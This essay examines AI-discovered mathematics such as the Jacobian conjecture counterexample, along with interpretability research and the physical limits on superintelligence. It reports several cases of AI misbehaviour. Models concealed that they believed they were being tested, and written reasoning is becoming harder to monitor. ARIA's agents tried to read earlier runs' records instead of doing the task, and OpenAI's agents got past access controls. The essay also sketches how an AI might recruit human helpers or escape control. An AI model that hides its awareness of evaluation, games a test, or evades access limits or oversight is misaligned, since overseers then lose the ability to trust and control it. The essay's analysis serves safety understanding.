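The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that inputs close enough together never share an output. According to the conjecture, inputs far apart can't share one either. A car park's spiral ramp, viewed from above, shows how the two conditions could differ. Cars close together on the ramp are never in the same spot, but cars on different floors can be.

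Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false. The whole message, which forms the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, was nearly as short as the mathematics. Alpöge had used the company's model Claude Fable, which found a map with three inputs. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the inputs, the three outputs are:

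- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm. For the second input, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. To show that the map is also locally invertible, mathematicians calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point. The determinant is always −2, and a map whose determinant is never zero is locally invertible.

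Finding the map was much harder. Tao, a Fields medallist, notes that the determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which had to be zero. Three general polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. That is far too few to make this look likely, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and the part of the program that applies those rules is small enough for experts to inspect. People can therefore trust the result without trusting the AI or following its thinking, but they still have to check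 that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Other people explained the example almost at once. By 21 July they had described it in geometric terms, and Tao had written a simpler version for his blog, What's new. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. Any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, inputs close together give different cubics, because a small change can't swap one factor for another.

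The last step was to show that a suitable slice of this space of polynomials is ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao could verify this by calculation, so he was certain of the result, but he wrote that he lacked a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this step.

In August, four mathematicians used AI to disprove the HRT conjecture, which said that copies of a fading signal, shifted in time and pitch, can never cancel out exactly. Their counterexample uses twelve copies. Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, praised them for writing the final argument by hand, with a readable overview and independent numerical checks. How well people understand an AI's discovery depends partly on whether someone puts in this work.

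These two results were unusually easy to check. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no list of points could have proved it. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but confirming that an early move was the best may take as much searching as finding it. A proof assistant can't certify that an economic plan will leave people better off in fifty years, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem without assuming most of the answer.

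### What a correct answer leaves out

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will announce solutions too fast for anyone to do this, and that the ideas behind them will never become part of mathematics.

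In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". Human mathematics already includes arguments that no individual can fully absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades of work and thousands of pages. Nguyen expects it may "take a village" to interpret what AI produces, and doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

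A thousand readers could divide the ten-million-page explanation into 10,000 pages each. Each would understand one part and trust the others about the rest, as most scientists already do. But this doesn't answer the medallists' worry about speed. If 1,000 experts each explain one AI result a week, they can explain about 50,000 a year. If AI systems produce more than that, the rest will be correct but unexplained, even if people could understand every one of them.

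The medallists think companies and mathematicians can still decide how much effort goes into understanding AI's ideas. They don't claim that those ideas are beyond us, and their view is nearly the opposite of what Vinge's wall suggests.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Mathematicians can study why a theorem is true without knowing what happened inside the AI that found it. But an AI's aims can't be judged from its behaviour alone, because it can behave well in a test for reasons that won't apply afterwards. Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning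 is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability research looks at the numbers inside a model instead. Anthropic's team long hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how they work together. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions support Yampolskiy's view that a full account may be out of reach, but two teams changing their priorities after several years doesn't prove it.

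Researchers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One receives the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some moment and describes it in words. The other must rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

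Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of a model's aims if the model knows that someone is checking.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so in principle the two copies could develop a code in which a sentence about gardening carried information about arithmetic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

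A convincing description can be wrong in other ways too. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in AI. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by also running a method on a random network and distrusting any explanation that looks no better than the ones it produces there.

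In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding models from the inside. Researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, partly because the last layer of an early image model made almost no sense. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and weak research tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

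Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, models are much less alien than the shoggoth cartoon suggests. But researchers who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out how billions of them combine to determine whether a model obeys an instruction.

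## How much power intelligence alone can give

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. If it could also analyse all that data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. People who expect a superintelligence to be all-knowing usually reason in a similar way that, because the world follows laws, a clever enough mind could work out what will happen and arrange to get what it wants.

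Laplace imagined an intelligence with perfect data as well as a perfect mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) drop the perfect data and ask which tasks a superintelligence would do badly if it had as much memory and computing power as it wanted but was still subject to the laws of physics. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the same investigation, compares three games. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no mind could beat them at it. In chess, the best humans were far from perfect, and computers now beat them. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, and more intelligence hardly helps.

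### Predicting a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, reduces the game to a ball bouncing between three round disks, with no friction and no slope. Because the disks are curved, a ball that hits slightly to one side of the predicted point also rebounds at a slightly different angle, so the error in its predicted position grows as it crosses to the next disk. If the disks have radius *R* and stand a distance *L* apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*. For disks of radius 2 cm with gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce.

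Once the error is as large as a disk, you can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. If the error starts at *ε* and each bounce multiplies it by *k*, this happens after about log(*R*/*ε*)/log(*k*) bounces, where *R* is the disk's radius. For example, if *R* = 1 cm, *k* = 10 and the initial error is the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m), prediction fails after 8 bounces. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely adds only 3 more. Heninger's figures, a factor of 5 and a radius of 2 cm, give slightly more bounces.

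| Error in the starting position | Bounces before prediction fails |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ m | 8 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (the width of an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹³ m | 16 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

Heninger stops at 12 bounces because he thinks Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as an 80-gram pinball, for which the principle only starts to matter at around 10⁻¹⁷ m. But the correction makes little difference, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

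Weather is chaotic in the same way. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place. Better instruments would extend useful forecasts by only a few days. The averages remain a good guide, so someone who can't say whether it will rain in Mumbai on a particular day next July can still say the month will be wet. In some chaotic systems, even the averages drift unpredictably.

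AI Impacts applies this to people. Small disturbances in networks of neurons can grow large in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. That would rule out stories in which an AI makes one remark that changes your tone of voice to the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories for killing everyone. An AI could still make ordinary guesses about people, which are often right. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much the chaos in neurons affects what a person does.

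### Control without prediction

Expert pinball players, as Heninger describes, avoid the part of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic rather than try to predict twelve bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument proves too much, because if chaos made long-term planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. This doesn't refute Heninger, who claims only that some skills have low ceilings. But it does show that a sceptic about superintelligence would still have to establish that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Nobody has shown this, and it would be odd if science were almost finished. The paper also points out that people can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum swings wildly, but shaking it fast enough holds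 it upright.

LessWrong commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made a similar point about weather, which people handle mostly by preparing for whatever comes. A roof, for example, protects them without a forecast. Some added that chaotic systems should be easy to steer, because a tiny push has large effects later. Others replied that steering works only for someone who keeps watching and pushing, and that opponents can push back.

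Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Even the cleverest mind can only expect to break even at rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses by rolling a die. But few real conflicts are like that, and a general who chose every move by rolling a die would lose to a competent enemy.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Unlike the pinball player, who knows the laws of motion and lacks only precise measurements, the people in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) have to discover the laws from very little data. Their average IQ is 140, and one night they see the stars start flickering in a pattern aimed at Earth. The message arrives at one bit per second. After a month and a half, they have about four million bits, which turn out to be a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the fifth picture, scientists can predict almost exactly what they will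 see, because they have worked out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions of space.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis under "direct consideration", though perhaps not as its favourite.

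His argument is about how much a mind could learn in theory, and it measures evidence in bits, like his argument about *The Matrix*. Suppose general relativity could fit in a 1,000-bit computer program, and an ideal reasoner initially gave every program of that length odds of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A thousand bits of relevant evidence could then make general relativity a serious candidate, and a single video frame contains millions of bits.

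titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s timeline models, is a computational physicist and checked the claim in detail. The weak point is the word "relevant", because hardly any of those millions of bits are about gravity. Newton's law says that masses attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. On a webcam, the apples fall side by side and don't approach each other, so to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, they look like evidence against Newton.

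To believe in Newton's law, that viewer would have to assume that an unseen object, vastly heavier than anything in the picture, lies below it. A simpler explanation is that the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or that the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. More frames of the same apple wouldn't settle the matter, because the twentieth frame adds almost nothing to the first nineteen. The apple and grass in titotal's own pictures were computer graphics, made with software that doesn't include relativity.

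The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's claim a little. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that someone in a closed, accelerating box couldn't tell acceleration from gravity. A superintelligence might well have the same thought while watching an apple, and might write down equations for it. But mathematicians invent many theories that describe nothing real. If Yudkowsky means only that a superintelligence would invent the theory, he may be right, but the apple would have little to do with it. If he means that three frames would give it good reason to take the theory seriously as a description of our world, titotal's objections are convincing.

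Physicists needed special equipment to get the relevant evidence, and no amount of thought about a webcam video could replace their measurements. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s with a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the apparatus that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used in 1887 to look for the Earth's motion through the ether. The apparatus split and recombined a beam of light on a stone slab floating in mercury.

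Yet Einstein had few observations that called for a new theory of gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they were too few to generalise from, so Einstein must have leapt to his premises and then worked out their consequences. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a great mind can do a lot with little data, though Einstein also built on what earlier physicists had learned. Zahavy thinks today's language models could work out the consequences but can't make the leap.

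### Attempts to test the claim

In 2022 a LessWrong user turned the story into a competition, *Contest: An Alien Message*. Readers had two weeks to find the process that had produced an unexplained file, and they did it in two days. The file was a list of 2,095 numbers, in which each new number came from earlier ones by a rule such as "multiply these two and add one". One participant complained that the file wasn't very alien, because it stored the numbers in a standard computer format. The bigger difference from the apple is that the file contained everything the rule had produced and nothing else. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* also reports that a program recovered 100 textbook physics formulas from data. The researchers had generated that data from the formulas, so somebody had already chosen the right quantities to measure.

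Other researchers have given AI systems messier problems. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a language model trained only on text from before 1900. Its maker told it about experiments that led to quantum physics and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it mostly failed. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obey Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each solar system.

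These models were far from superintelligent, so their failures don't show what a superintelligence could infer. But as the second experiment showed, a system can learn regularities in its data without finding the simple law behind them.

AI agents do better when they can run experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports a test by ARIA, the British research funding agency. Its staff invented five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike any on Earth, and gave the agents simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find them. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the invented chemistry. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither of the newest models tested found more than three out of five. ARIA didn't penalise wrong laws, so these scores are generous, but stronger models have come out since June. The agents also tried to read the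 records of earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the laws, until ARIA locked the records away.

### Searches that outgrow every computer

The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. He says this takes infinite computing power. The method would still be impractical if it stopped at programs of 1,000 bits, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. If every atom in the visible universe had tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10¹¹⁰.

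In many problems, each small addition multiplies the work. A computer that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to go through every key of a standard 128-bit cipher. Doubling the computer's speed makes up for only one extra bit in the key.

Intelligence helps most by finding a way around a brute-force search. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but they used methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes at once. A thief who wants an encrypted file can trick an employee into handing over the key instead of trying every possible key. A superintelligence would be limited by the computation that brute force requires only where no shortcut exists and there is no easier way to get the same thing.

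### Experiments and electricity

Faster thinking doesn't make cells divide faster or metal fatigue sooner. Suppose a research project takes nine months of thought and three months of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under seven hours, but the experiments would still take three months. The project would go about four times as fast, which is the most that any increase in thinking speed could achieve.

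A cleverer researcher can also spend less time waiting for results by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. How much time this saves depends on the question. Mathematicians need no laboratory, but directly testing whether a drug is safe after five years of use requires someone to take it for five years.

Copies of an AI also need computers and power. If each copy used a kilowatt, a large data centre drawing a gigawatt could run a million copies, while a billion copies would need over a quarter of the world's electricity. The kilowatt is a guess, and better chips and software would reduce it. The laws of physics permit computers far more efficient than today's, but construction time is a nearer limit, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. To get more of them, an AI would have to buy them, persuade people to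 build them or take them over.

*The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues for dropping the word "superintelligence" because what researchers describe under that name is ordinary intelligence with better resources and faster execution. This view understates what a better kind of thinking might add, but it draws attention to the equipment, which people can count and control.

### Theorems and office work in 2026

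On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Together they did about a century of non-stop work in less than four days. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

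Whoever deserves the credit, this is strong evidence of what many agents working fast can do, though mathematics is the most favourable case, since the agents needed no new data and could check their own steps. The same equations describe the air, but solving the problem doesn't let forecasters predict the weather even an hour further ahead, because they lack exact measurements.

AI also does well on physics that doesn't require a laboratory. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that physicists rechecked 250 AI answers that standard tests had marked wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors. The rest came from problems with the tests.

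The same systems do worse at everyday office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave it work from their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It and the other leading model each averaged 65%.

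The group repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

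These failures are faults of judgement and have nothing to do with chaos or a shortage of electricity. A better model might not have them, so they show that current systems fall short of superintelligence, but they don't show any limit on what a superintelligence could do. They are still a reason not to infer general power from brilliance at one thing.

According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, machines smarter than people have certainly arrived, "and yet…the world remains much the same", unlike in science fiction. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools under human control. Change may be slow because intelligence gives less power than people thought without factories, data and permission, or because companies need more than a year or two to reorganise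 around it, as they did with electricity. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

### Power over people

An AI without a body or money could get people to do physical work for it and give it money, so its power would depend largely on how well it could persuade them. AI Impacts suspected in 2023 that the limit on persuasion might be fairly low, partly because nobody could predict a person's reactions by simulating their brain.

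AI does not need simulation to persuade people better than human experts do. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla in November 2026, reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion whenever a particular economic policy came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

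So the AI was persuasive when it argued its case directly, but hardly at all when it slipped arguments into other conversations. The small effect in those conversations counts against the idea that a chatbot could greatly change its users' views without their noticing. Even the larger effect of direct argument is far from mind control, since changing someone's opinion about economic policy is much easier than getting them to betray an employer. But an AI looking for helpers wouldn't need to persuade everyone. If one stranger in 10,000 agreed to run an errand for it, a million conversations would produce 100 helpers.

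Intelligence may also matter less at the top of politics and business than in the professions. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, so people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world, and because voters and boards may choose leaders for their charisma. An AI that can out-argue debate champions may also have charisma.

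### Dangerous without being godlike

All these limits apply to people too. Humans can't forecast next month's weather or search 10³⁰¹ programs either, and a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would only need to be better than its opponents. One LessWrong reader made this point by imagining an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed, with robot bodies around the world. It wouldn't know everything, but it could do far more than humanity can.

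The end of "That Alien Message" makes a better case for taking superintelligence seriously than the apple example does. The people in the story discover that they live in a simulation run by slow, dim aliens, and they escape in three days of the aliens' time, which is half a billion years of their own. They do it without perfect foresight, by reading the aliens' physics papers, breaking into computers, and paying an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of vials that came in the post. They succeed through speed, patience and the aliens' experiments, and only the speed is exaggerated beyond anything now foreseeable.

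A superintelligence with nothing except its intelligence could do little, since it would have no way to learn about the world or affect it. But developers give AI systems computers, internet access, money and tools, because the systems would be useless otherwise. The need for chips, power and experiments would also slow Good's intelligence explosion, though an AI already running in a large data centre might improve a good deal before it needed more of them.

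People could stop an AI by withholding the things it would depend on, as long as they noticed in time. OpenAI's agents got past access controls in May and June 2026 without godlike powers, and the company took months to discover or disclose what they had done.
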